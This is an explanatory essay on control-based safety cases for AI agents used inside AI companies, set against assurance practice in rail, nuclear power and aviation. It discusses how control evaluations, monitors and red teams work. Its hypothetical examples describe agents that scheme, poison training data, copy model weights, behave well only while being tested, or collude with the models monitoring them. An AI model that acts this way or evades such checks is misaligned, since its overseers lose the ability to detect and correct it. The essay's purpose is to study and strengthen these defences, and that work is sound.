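# Control-based safety cases for internal AI agents, compared with assurance cases in aviation, rail and nuclear power

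## Safety cases, AI control and internal deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and someone else, often a regulator, judges it before the system enters service. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms in Britain have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers and companies have tried to apply the method to AI. One version, the control-based safety case, covers AI agents that work inside the company that developed them. In it, the developer claims that monitoring, access limits and human response would prevent serious harm even if the agent were trying to cause it. The developer therefore does not have to claim that the agent is harmless or well-intentioned.

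Writers on AI often take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches an example of each for a general-purpose AI model. The sample objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence comes from capability tests and reports by outside testers. The scope records who can use the model and how much it may improve before the developer has to write a new case. The paper offers this example as an illustration and does not claim that it would be sound.

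A safety case differs from an ordinary safety report in two ways. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. The developer also has to show an outcome, namely that the risk is acceptable. Following every applicable standard and running the best known tests may not be enough to show this.

### From fixed rules to the operator's argument

In 1862, part of the pumping engine at Hartley Colliery, a coal mine in Northumberland, snapped and blocked the only shaft, and 204 men below ran out of air and died. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. In a lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996), the Scottish judge Lord Cullen used this story as an example of the older way of regulating danger, which imposed the same specific duty on every mine.

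Fixed rules have the advantage that people know what the law expects of them, and an inspector can tell fairly easily whether they have done it. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), an offshore safety official in Australia, recalls British rules of 1965 that required an appointed person to inspect and test the safety devices on a power press after each setting of its tools. Many people credited those rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, but Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to show it, and he believes the rules would have achieved less without active inspectors.

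Detailed rules work less well for plants where accidents come from several things going wrong together. The next disaster is unlikely to repeat the last one, so a rule written after the last one may not cover it. Detailed rules also go out of date, and an operator who has complied with all of them can come to feel that safety is the rule-maker's job. Britain responded by legally requiring operators to look for the hazards themselves. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, a plant needs a licence to operate. Wilkinson describes a standard licence condition that requires the holder to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in its guide for inspectors, largely leaves the content and level of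 detail to the operator.

Chemical plants came next. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people, and in 1976 a pesticide plant at Seveso in Italy released highly toxic substances over the surrounding area. A European directive followed, and in 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to describe in writing what could go badly wrong and what they had done about it. The regulator could demand improvements, but it did not formally accept the document.

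Offshore oil operators did not yet have to submit safety cases when, on 6 July 1988, fires and explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Because of the particular hazards offshore, he also recommended a step that the chemical regulations had not required, which was for the regulator to formally accept the case before the activity could lawfully go ahead. The new regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to an evaluation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had to judge the cases. Operators submitted 215 cases for existing installations and designs, and all but one arrived on time, as Oil & Gas Journal's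 *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported. Similar regulations for the railways followed in 1994.

The company writes its own rules, but once the regulator has accepted an offshore safety case, the company commits an offence if it departs from the procedures in it. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". He did not want to abolish fixed rules, and thought a regulator should choose the mix of rules and objectives subject by subject. After Piper Alpha, the law required emergency shutdown valves on offshore platforms and specified where they had to go. "Prescription alone could not have done the job," Wilkinson wrote in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to a critic of safety cases. He thought safety cases were not enough alone either, and that they need a competent, independent regulator who may prohibit the activity.

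Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with rules as ways for a government to regulate AI. Rules are usually public, cheaper to comply with and easier to enforce consistently. Safety cases allow for safety methods that nobody has codified yet and give the work to the people who know the system best, but reviewing them takes judgement, so an inadequate case may pass. They think safety cases suit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) fairly well, because experts cannot yet say which precise measures reliably reduce the risk, and developers know far more than any regulator. The developer's greater knowledge makes it the natural author of a safety case, but also makes the case harder for anyone else to check.

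### Agents at work inside the company

An AI agent here means a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps, for example by running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes publicly available models when staff run them with wider access or weaker safety filters.

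AI companies have only recently begun using agents internally at this scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code it merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

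Agents doing this kind of work need access that no outside customer gets. They may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, including runs that shape the next model. They may also get this access before the model is announced or released. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it to the public. During that time, few people outside the company can examine the system.

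Delaney and colleagues focus on two kinds of harm from an agent acting on its own initiative. It could sabotage research, for instance by corrupting its successor's training data or the tests meant to catch problems in that successor. Or it could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to somewhere the developer's safeguards no longer apply. Plain incompetence, such as writing buggy code when a task is too hard, is outside their scope and mostly outside the scope of control-based safety cases.

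People review very little of this activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this is at most about one in a million of all the agents' transcripts. Oversight could still be effective if the filtering selects the right 50, but it depends almost entirely on that filtering, which is largely done by AI.

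A company also can't count on finding a model's problems before its staff start using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of the company's own safeguards, treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release.

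California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, and to follow it. As in the offshore regime Cullen proposed, companies are bound by rules they wrote themselves. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, whereas an offshore operator first needed the regulator to accept its safety case.

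### Three grounds for calling an AI system safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the arguments a developer could make about such an agent according to what each depends on. Suppose the agent has permission to launch training runs, and the harm is that it secretly corrupts the training of the next model.

An *inability* argument is that the agent could not do this even with nobody watching, because it lacks the skill. The developer trains the agent as hard as it can on stand-in tasks that the sabotage would require, and shows that it still fails them. A *control* argument grants that the agent might manage it if left alone, and holds that in the actual setting it would not get away with it: a monitor would flag the attempt, or the agent would lack a permission it needed, or a person would step in before the damage was done. A *trustworthiness* argument grants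 even that the agent could succeed, and holds that it will not try. (Clymer and colleagues add a fourth ground, deference, for a later time when people might rely on the word of AI advisers that other AI systems are safe.)

They expected developers to rely on these grounds roughly in that order as models improved, and internal agents illustrate why. It is hard to argue that an agent lacks the skill to tamper with training code when its job is to write that code. Trustworthiness is hard to establish because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Clymer and colleagues thought that strong trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would probably need fundamental research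 advances.

In a control-based safety case, the developer assumes that some of its agents are looking for the best available way to do harm, and assesses whether they would succeed. The developer therefore doesn't have to establish what goals its agents actually have. This deliberate pessimism is most of the approach's appeal, because an argument that holds for an agent trying to cause a disaster should also hold for one that is merely odd or careless in the same setting.

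The main evidence in a control-based safety case is a control evaluation. A red team, a group tasked with defeating the safeguards, plays the part of a hostile agent or builds one, and the developer measures how often the control measures stop it. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used control evaluations as its example when it described what it wanted from safety case research. It noted that the example leaves many choices open, including the setting in which the model works, the kinds of control mechanism, and the limits on the red team, such as whether it may keep refining its attacks. A result means little unless these choices are stated. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) recommended running control evaluations before anyone inside the company gets access to a new system.

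A control argument assumes the agent has bad intentions, but it must still establish a limit on what the agent can do against the safeguards. The red team therefore has to be about as good as the agent at finding ways around them. If the agent is better, the test will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Inability arguments have the same weakness, and Clymer and colleagues already considered this one of the harder points to justify.

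### How safety cases entered AI

Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024. That year AISI also began a programme of safety case "sketches", detailed drafts of parts of a case for models more advanced than any that then existed. Its partners were two frontier developers and several research groups, including Redwood Research, which worked on AI control. AISI wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models so far ahead of current ones, and that the sketches would involve a good deal of guessing. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues argued that companies and governments should adopt safety cases. By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written some form of safety case into their plans for more dangerous models.

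None of this settled what level of risk is acceptable. As example thresholds for the probability of a catastrophe, Buhl and colleagues gave one in ten million per year, and Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% over the deployment period. The two papers define catastrophe differently, but if the deployment period is a year, their thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. The builders and assessors of a nuclear plant would be unlikely to start so far apart.

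Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, raise a sharper objection. They argue that the AI literature borrows the name and much of the reasoning behind safety cases but leaves out most of the method. An aircraft engine is safe, they write, because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. AI researchers tend to start from a finished model and argue that it did nothing dangerous when they tested it. The usual reason for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in other industries, but that reason does not hold if AI researchers leave out the techniques those industries use.

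This seems right as a conditional, and it is most damaging to arguments about the model, since developers train a model and then have to find out what they have made. Control measures are somewhat different because people design the monitors and permissions. A developer could in principle justify them the way an engineer justifies a braking system, by how they work as well as by how they performed in tests, though developers may not do so in practice.

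OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because AI behaviour becomes complex in new ways with each new level of capability. But developers are already using AI agents internally and must decide now whether they have good enough grounds to continue. Those grounds increasingly consist of control measures and tests in which a red team tried to defeat those measures. Does an argument based on such tests meet the standard expected of a safety case for a reactor or a North Sea platform before it may start operating?

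## How aviation, rail and nuclear power build a safety case

Rail, nuclear power and aviation have no shared standard and require different documents. The maker of a civil airliner does not have to write anything called a safety case. Engineers who do write safety cases tend to arrange them similarly, with one claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. They commonly draw this tree in one of two notations.

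### Drawing the argument

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. Its users now maintain it through the Safety-Critical Systems Club, whose *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main kinds of element.

A *goal* (a rectangle on the diagram) is a claim, for instance that a system can tolerate the failure of any single component. A *strategy* (a parallelogram) explains how a group of smaller goals together supports the larger one above them, for instance because each smaller goal addresses one hazard. A *solution* (a circle) points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. *Context* is the information needed to interpret a goal or strategy, such as the system version, the site or the list of hazards. An *assumption* (an oval marked A) is a statement that the argument needs to be true but that the author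 deliberately leaves unsupported. A *justification* (an oval marked J) gives the author's reason for considering a goal or strategy acceptable, such as an industry standard that permits that kind of argument.

In a GSN diagram, arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks a claim that the author has not developed. The GSN standard states that drawing an argument this way does not make it true, though it helps readers find the step they disagree with.

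Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has fewer parts than Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) equates a CAE claim with a GSN goal, and a CAE argument with a GSN strategy. In GSN the strategy is optional and a goal connects directly to its evidence, so an author can place a test report under a claim without explaining why the report supports it. (Version 3 of GSN has an optional extension for this explanation.) In CAE the author must also include an argument between the lowest claims and the evidence. If a claim depends on testing, the author has to use that argument to defend the inference from the tests to real use.

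### A level crossing, from top claim to evidence

Suppose a country road crosses a single railway track. When a train passes a detector 1,000 metres away, red lights stop the road traffic and two barriers come down. Part of a GSN argument for this invented crossing, written out as a list, might look like this:

- Goal 1: The crossing is acceptably safe for people on the road.
  - Context: One track, present levels of road and rail traffic, and the railway's own definition of "acceptably safe".
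  - Strategy: Take each known hazard in turn and show that the design deals with it.
    - Justification: The railway's design rules accept an argument by hazard.
    - Goal 2: The barriers are down before any train arrives.
      - Assumption: No train approaches at more than 100 km/h.
      - Goal 3: The detector registers every train.
        - Solution: Records of 2,000 trains in July, all of them detected.
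        - Defeater: The July trains were heavy, and the rails were clean.
      - Goal 4: The barriers are down within 25 seconds of detection.
        - Solution: Timing tests.
      - Goal 5: If the detector, the power supply or a barrier fails, a signal stops the train short of the road.
        - Solution: A failure analysis, and tests with deliberate faults.
    - Goal 6: The barriers do not trap a vehicle on the track. (Undeveloped.)

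The whole argument for Goal 2 depends on the assumption about train speed. A train at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover the 1,000 metres, so it arrives 11 seconds after the barriers are down. At 160 km/h it takes 22.5 seconds and arrives while they are still moving. The crossing's supplier can't enforce a speed limit, so it has to leave that to the railway. Adelard, which makes software for drawing safety cases, says one use of an assumption is to mark a matter that another party has to deal with.

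A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. The detector in this example passes an electric current from one rail to the other through the train's wheels. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails can block the current, especially under a light train. This is an *undercutting* defeater, because Goal 3 may still be true but the July records no longer justify believing it. A driver's report that the barriers were up when his train arrived in November would be a *rebutting* defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false. The supplier could respond by fitting a detector that counts wheels instead, or by repeating the trial in autumn with light trains. The first version of GSN had no standard way to show defeaters. In the current version, as the research institute fortiss describes it, a defeater can challenge any element, including an assumption or a piece of evidence.

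### Rail

The electronic controls of a real crossing would come under EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics. European signalling rules make the standard compulsory for changes to the European Train Control System, according to Ricardo's *Safety Management*, an engineering consultancy's article. A safety case under EN 50129 has six parts, which Railway News' *Europe’s EN 50129* describes. Applied to the crossing, they would be:

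1. Definition of the system: what the crossing consists of, where its boundaries are and what it does.
2. Quality management report: evidence that the supplier ran the project under a suitable quality system.
3. Safety management report: evidence that people did the safety work that the safety plan promised.
4. Technical safety report: the hazard analyses, failure analyses, calculations and test results that show the design meets its safety targets.
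5. Related safety cases: the cases for components that the crossing relies on, such as a bought-in detector.
6. Conclusion: the supplier's statement that the crossing is safe enough for its stated use, provided that the user observes any conditions.

The quality and safety management reports describe how people worked, including how the supplier tried to avoid mistakes, and would be unusual in most AI evaluations. Railways want them because testing cannot be relied on to find every kind of fault. Engineers can measure how often a relay wears out, but a mistake in a specification is there from the first day and may only show up in a situation that nobody thought to test.

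The draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the newest edition, defines a safety case as a "documented demonstration" that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. This is narrower than the GSN standard's definition, a reasoned and compelling argument that a system will operate as intended. For example, if nobody thought of leaves on the rails, the requirements would not cover them, and the supplier could show full compliance for a detector that leaves cause to fail every autumn. The hazard analysis is part of the case, so an assessor can still challenge it, but only after noticing the omission.

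Rail practice also separates a component from its use. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, allows for three levels of safety case in its 2021 *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*. A manufacturer might write one case for a barrier motor and another for a standard two-barrier crossing, and both would save work later. But only a case for the specific application, such as the crossing on a particular road, can support a request to put that crossing into service. Tests of an AI model on its own are closer to the case for the motor, while a case for the model with its actual tools, permissions and monitors inside one company corresponds to the case for the specific crossing.

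The Irish regulator requires applicants to keep every heading, even when they consider a section irrelevant, and to explain why it is irrelevant. EN 50129 prescribes the contents of the case in similar detail but does not prescribe a notation. Suppliers often present the argument as a GSN diagram, according to Railway News' *EN 50129* (2026), but a case can have all six parts without one.

### Nuclear power

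A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions. Condition 14 requires safety cases that cover design, construction, manufacture, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. For a new reactor, the operator writes the case in stages, with one version before construction and fuller versions before commissioning and operation.

Condition 23 requires the safety case for any operation that may affect safety to identify the limits and conditions that the plant has to stay within, which the licence calls operating rules. If the case holds only while the coolant stays below a certain temperature, that temperature becomes an operating rule, and an operator that exceeds it breaches its licence. If a level crossing came under the same regime, the 100 km/h assumption would become a legal limit. Other conditions require written instructions for staff, regular maintenance of the equipment that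 safety depends on, periodic review of the case, and control of modifications.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how nuclear plants use separate protection systems to keep a reactor within set limits. These limits are on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, so the protection system does not need a detailed picture of what is happening in the core. Control measures around an AI agent follow the same idea. The comparison fails in one respect, because an AI agent, unlike a reactor core, might look for gaps in its monitoring.

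The British nuclear site licence does not prescribe a notation for the safety case. British nuclear engineers commonly speak of claims, arguments and evidence, but much of a real case is ordinary prose, tables and calculations. In the United States, by contrast, federal rules list what a reactor's safety analysis report must contain.

### Aviation

Within civil aviation, air traffic management most resembles the British nuclear model. Under European Union rules, an air traffic service provider that wants to change its system, for example by replacing the software behind its radar displays, must produce a complete and documented argument that the change will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has published a manual for writing such cases that uses a form of GSN.

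British military aircraft also need explicit safety cases. The Ministry of Defence guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, on ASEMS Online, presents the two as similar techniques for explaining how the evidence supports the top claim, and an author can use either.

A civil airliner must be certified before it enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The manufacturer's main safety document is a system safety assessment. Engineers list the ways each function can fail, grade the effects from negligible to catastrophic, and set requirements according to severity. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, and such a failure must be so improbable that it is not expected to occur during the life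 of all aircraft of that type.

The severity of a failure also determines how thoroughly the manufacturer has to check the function's software. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also produce every possible outcome of each decision in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the program acts only when the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is closed, tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the program acts.

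The manufacturer then shows the authority that it has met the objectives for the level. It does not have to argue that meeting them makes the software safe enough, because the committee that wrote the standard already made that judgement, though it left most of its reasoning unstated. In a safety-case regime, the operator has to supply that reasoning. This is a difference of degree, because certifying authorities can accept other ways of showing compliance, and EN 50129 prescribes many of the methods a rail supplier uses.

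Certification has a very good record at the task DO-178C addresses. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that no modern aircraft accident had resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, even though the methods are mostly code review, static analysis (checking code without running it) and testing. They attribute the accidents that did happen to flaws in the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them, citing the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The aircraft's MCAS flight control software could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and the safety work had not addressed how likely or dangerous that fault was.

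AI developers cannot adopt DO-178C as it stands, because its tests are designed for programs whose behaviour is written in their code. A test suite could run every line of code behind a language model and reveal almost nothing about what the model will do, since its behaviour comes from the weights. The standard would suit the permission systems around an agent much better, because these are ordinary software, but it would only partly suit the monitors, many of which are also language models.

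Some air traffic organisations, military projects and rail suppliers use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), but neither the rail standard EN 50129 nor the British nuclear site licence requires it, and civil aircraft certification mostly involves no explicit safety case to draw. Publishing a GSN diagram therefore does not show that an AI developer meets the standard of any of these industries, and the absence of one does not count against the developer.

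### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby thought that existing assurance cases had worked well for traditional systems but had begun to work poorly when engineers applied them to systems with machine learning. Their remedy, Assurance 2.0, keeps the tree of claims and evidence but requires authors to justify each step more strictly.

In most safety cases, the smaller claims make the larger one likely without guaranteeing it. Goals 3, 4 and 5 of the level crossing could all be true, and a train could still arrive with the barriers up because a maintenance worker had left the crossing under manual control. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to add a "side claim" that these three goals cover every way Goal 2 could fail and give evidence for it, or to mark the gap if they can't. To keep the reasoning manageable, authors build the argument from five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing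 it with an equivalent one, making a vague term exact, calculating a value, and connecting a claim to evidence.

Side claims usually depend on some account of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to write these accounts down as theories, separate from the case, so that specialists can review them and other projects can reuse them. A good theory of train detection would list rust and leaves among the known causes of failure, and whoever wrote Goal 3 would have had to address them. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI assurance lacks such theories.

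They also want authors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Say the clean July records have a probability of 0.99 if the detector works all year, and 0.90 if it fails only on autumn leaves. The measure comes to about 0.05, so the 2,000 records are worth very little here. If a clean autumn trial had a probability of 0.99 with a good detector and 0.10 with a bad one, it would score about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting in actual numbers, and think "low", "medium" and "high" will often do. The question is just as useful for an AI monitor that has raised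 no alarms, since an agent that knows how to avoid the monitor would produce the same quiet record as a harmless one.

Safety case authors search for defeaters as part of the method, and record what they found and how they answered it. One purpose is to counter confirmation bias, since people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to read the evidence that way. A separate team may also write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe. This team has the easier job, because one strong defeater is enough for the countercase to succeed.

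The search for doubts ends when the case meets what Bloomfield and Rushby call the indefeasibility criterion. The team must have dealt with every doubt it identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always be left over, but the team must have examined them and consciously decided to accept them. Whether a case meets this criterion depends heavily on who searched for doubts, because a team that doesn't know about the hazard of leaves on the line can honestly report that no credible doubt remains.

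The criterion also does not give the probability that the top claim is true. If every step is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim at the bottom. With twenty such claims at 99% each, that is about 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review in which Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence and found that each could give implausible results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the "calculus of confidence" as very much a research topic. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence.

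*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, but the evidence for this claim has a defeater. The developer can defeat the defeater, mitigate it, or accept what remains as a residual doubt. The paper assumes, for illustration, that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns how quickly the monitoring detects attacks, not whether it can detect them. It notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how strong the evidence must be. A developer that used the method on its own monitoring would have to set its own threshold and defend it to whoever judges the case.

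## The argument from a control evaluation to a claim of safety

A control evaluation shows how often a red team got past the control measures in a test. The top claim of a safety case is about what will happen when a real agent does real work for months. Two proposals, from November 2024 and April 2025, set out the steps needed to get from the test result to that claim.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, worked out the more detailed of the two. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

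P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes)

Inability arguments are meant to show that the first or third factor is small, and trustworthiness arguments that the second is. A control argument addresses only the third factor and in effect sets the other two to 1, their worst value. If an agent set on causing harm would have less than a 1% chance of ever succeeding, the total risk is below 1%, whatever the agent's actual goals are. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the argument, and warn that any probabilities put into it today would very likely be miscalibrated.

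### An agent that prepares training data

Their example is an imaginary AI company that wants an agent to prepare datasets for training specialised models for its partners, such as a model that converts invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can run code in a closed-off environment and read the company's code and internal messages, but it has no open access to the internet. It can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. In late 2024 the best publicly known agents typically managed tasks of up to half an hour, and the authors expected AI companies to have agents as capable as the one in the example by early 2026.

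The harm in the example is data poisoning, in which the agent tampers with a dataset so that any model trained on it later misbehaves. The imaginary company tries the easier arguments first. It can't argue that the agent is unable to scheme, because the agent does well on most of the basic tests of whether it can reason about deceiving its overseers. The company then simulates the deployment without control measures and tells the agent to poison the data. The agent succeeds about half the time, so the company can't argue that the agent is unable to do the harm either, and has to base its safety case on control measures.

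The company now runs a contest. A blue team describes its control measures and argues that they would stop a hostile agent. A red team proposes a way to defeat them and a test that would show whether it works. A judge decides whether the failure would be serious, the test is good and the attack is fair. If the judge accepts the proposal, the red team runs the test. If the measures fail, the blue team must change them and a new round begins. The contest ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept. The red team can make new proposals after the agent has started work, and the judge can pause the agent if one of them is serious enough.

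The example uses invented numbers, and nobody ran the tests it describes. In it, the first two sets of measures fail. Against the third, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.75%, which accounts for attacks missed by the automated monitoring and the human reviewers, and for the agent's mistakes. The judge accepts this and the agent is deployed.

The paper does not explain why 0.75% is low enough. A rail supplier has to show that its design meets safety targets derived from the hazard analysis. Here the judge sees the result and then decides that it is low enough. A real company would be under pressure to launch at that point, so it would do better to set the threshold before seeing the result.

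### Checking everything the agent does

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety plans for AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. The second is to limit the damage if that training fails, by treating the model as a company would treat an employee it could not trust. They give the control safety case less than a page in a paper of over a hundred pages, and they call the whole approach a research agenda.

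The central claim of a control-based safety case is that if the system produced an output that would cause harm, the developer would notice and step in before the harm happened. To support this claim, the developer has to define the outcomes it must prevent. The most straightforward case then relies on monitoring all of the system's outputs. Shah and colleagues thought in 2025 that people could usually recognise an unsafe output from the systems of the time, and that the main difficulty was the number of outputs to check. A developer therefore needs AI models to do much of the checking, and has to show that these models would not help the agent by failing to report unsafe outputs.

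They too would use a control evaluation as evidence, and they add that the developer must justify the evaluation's design, including which models it treated as trustworthy and what it allowed each team to do. Otherwise, a developer could get a good result by allowing the red team to do very little.

### The argument as a GSN outline

Balesni and colleagues drew their argument in CAE. The diagram below shows one way to redraw it in GSN, including the claims about full coverage and collusion that Shah and colleagues require. Each claim at the bottom has a label showing what it mainly rests on.

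- Goal 1: Using the agent to prepare training data for one year does not pose an unacceptable risk.
  - Context: The agent's tools, permissions and users, the control measures, and the company's definition of an unacceptable outcome.
  - Strategy: Take each way in which the agent could cause serious harm in turn.
    - Assumption: The list of ways is complete. (Judgement.)
    - Goal 2: The agent is unlikely to poison the data successfully.
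      - Strategy: Suppose that the agent tries, and show that the company would stop it.
        - Goal 3: The control measures would catch an attempt with high probability.
          - Goal 4: In the control evaluation, the chance of a successful attack was at most 0.75%. (Measurement.)
            - Solution: Records of the control evaluation.
          - Goal 5: The red team was at least as good at defeating the control measures as the agent is. (Judgement.)
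          - Goal 6: The red team did not overlook a much better attack. (Judgement.)
          - Goal 7: The agent will not become much more capable during the year. (Judgement.)
          - Goal 8: The monitors work as well against a real hostile agent as they did against the red team's imitation of one. (Judgement.)
          - Goal 9: The models that act as monitors do not collude with the agent. (Judgement.)
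          - Goal 10: Everything the agent produces goes through the control measures. (Measurement.)
          - Goal 11: Monitoring, human review and shutdown work as well all year as they did in the test. (Staff behaviour.)
        - Goal 12: When staff catch the agent, they shut it down at once and investigate all the data it has produced. (Staff behaviour.)

The agent's hostility is part of a strategy here rather than an assumption, because Goal 2 is still true if the agent turns out to be harmless.

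Feakins and colleagues point out that a GSN solution is not itself a claim, so the 0.75% belongs in Goal 4, with the records beneath it as the solution. Goal 3 can still be false even if the records are accurate, for the same reason that 2,000 heavy trains on clean rails in July provided little evidence about the level crossing in November. Goals 5 to 9 have to rule out that possibility. Tests can inform all five, but someone still has to judge whether the imitation of a hostile agent was a good enough substitute for a real one.

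A developer could depend less on those five goals by leaving a safety margin. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which follows the structure of a 2025 control safety case sketch by AISI and Redwood Research, allows a developer to show that the margin is large enough to keep the total risk acceptable even if the deployment differs from the test. Suppose the company had decided beforehand that it could accept a 5% chance of a successful attack. A result of 0.75% would then stay within that limit even if the real agent succeeded six times as often as the red team. The company cannot measure the margin unless it has set a limit in advance.

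Goal 10 seems to be the easiest claim in the outline to check, since a company can compare its records of what its agents did with its records of what the monitors checked. The company has to keep repeating the check, because the claim becomes false as soon as an employee starts an agent outside the monitored system.

Goals 11 and 12 depend on how people behave. Balesni and colleagues expect human reviewers to become less alert after months without an incident, and suggest regular simulated attacks to keep them responsive and detect any decline. This would make part of Goal 11 measurable. Goal 12 depends on whether staff will stop an agent that colleagues are relying on. Stopping does fairly little harm in this example because the dataset is not urgent, and the reviewers see suspicious data before anyone uses it. Shah and colleagues note that in other settings doing nothing may be dangerous,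 because the agent may be running a process that needs constant adjustment. They suggest periodic drills in which the fallback takes over.

Balesni and colleagues leave out the evidence for these claims and say that satisfying the assumptions is in many cases an open research problem. In a strict GSN diagram, nearly every bottom-level goal would be marked as undeveloped.

### Why assume that the agent is hostile

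Researchers disagree about how to show that an advanced model has the goals its developer intended, and Balesni and colleagues doubted in 2024 whether a strong argument for this was possible at all. A developer that waited for such an argument might never get one, but it can build monitors, permissions and review procedures now. Shah and colleagues chose measures that fit easily into existing development partly because they found it plausible that very powerful systems would exist by 2030.

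Assuming that the model is hostile also gives a deceptive model less opportunity to spoil the test. Behaving well when it recognises a test does not help it, because the red team instructs or trains it to attack. The model could still attack badly on purpose, so the developer has to show that the red team got something close to the model's best effort. This is also hard, but it is a narrower problem than determining the model's goals.

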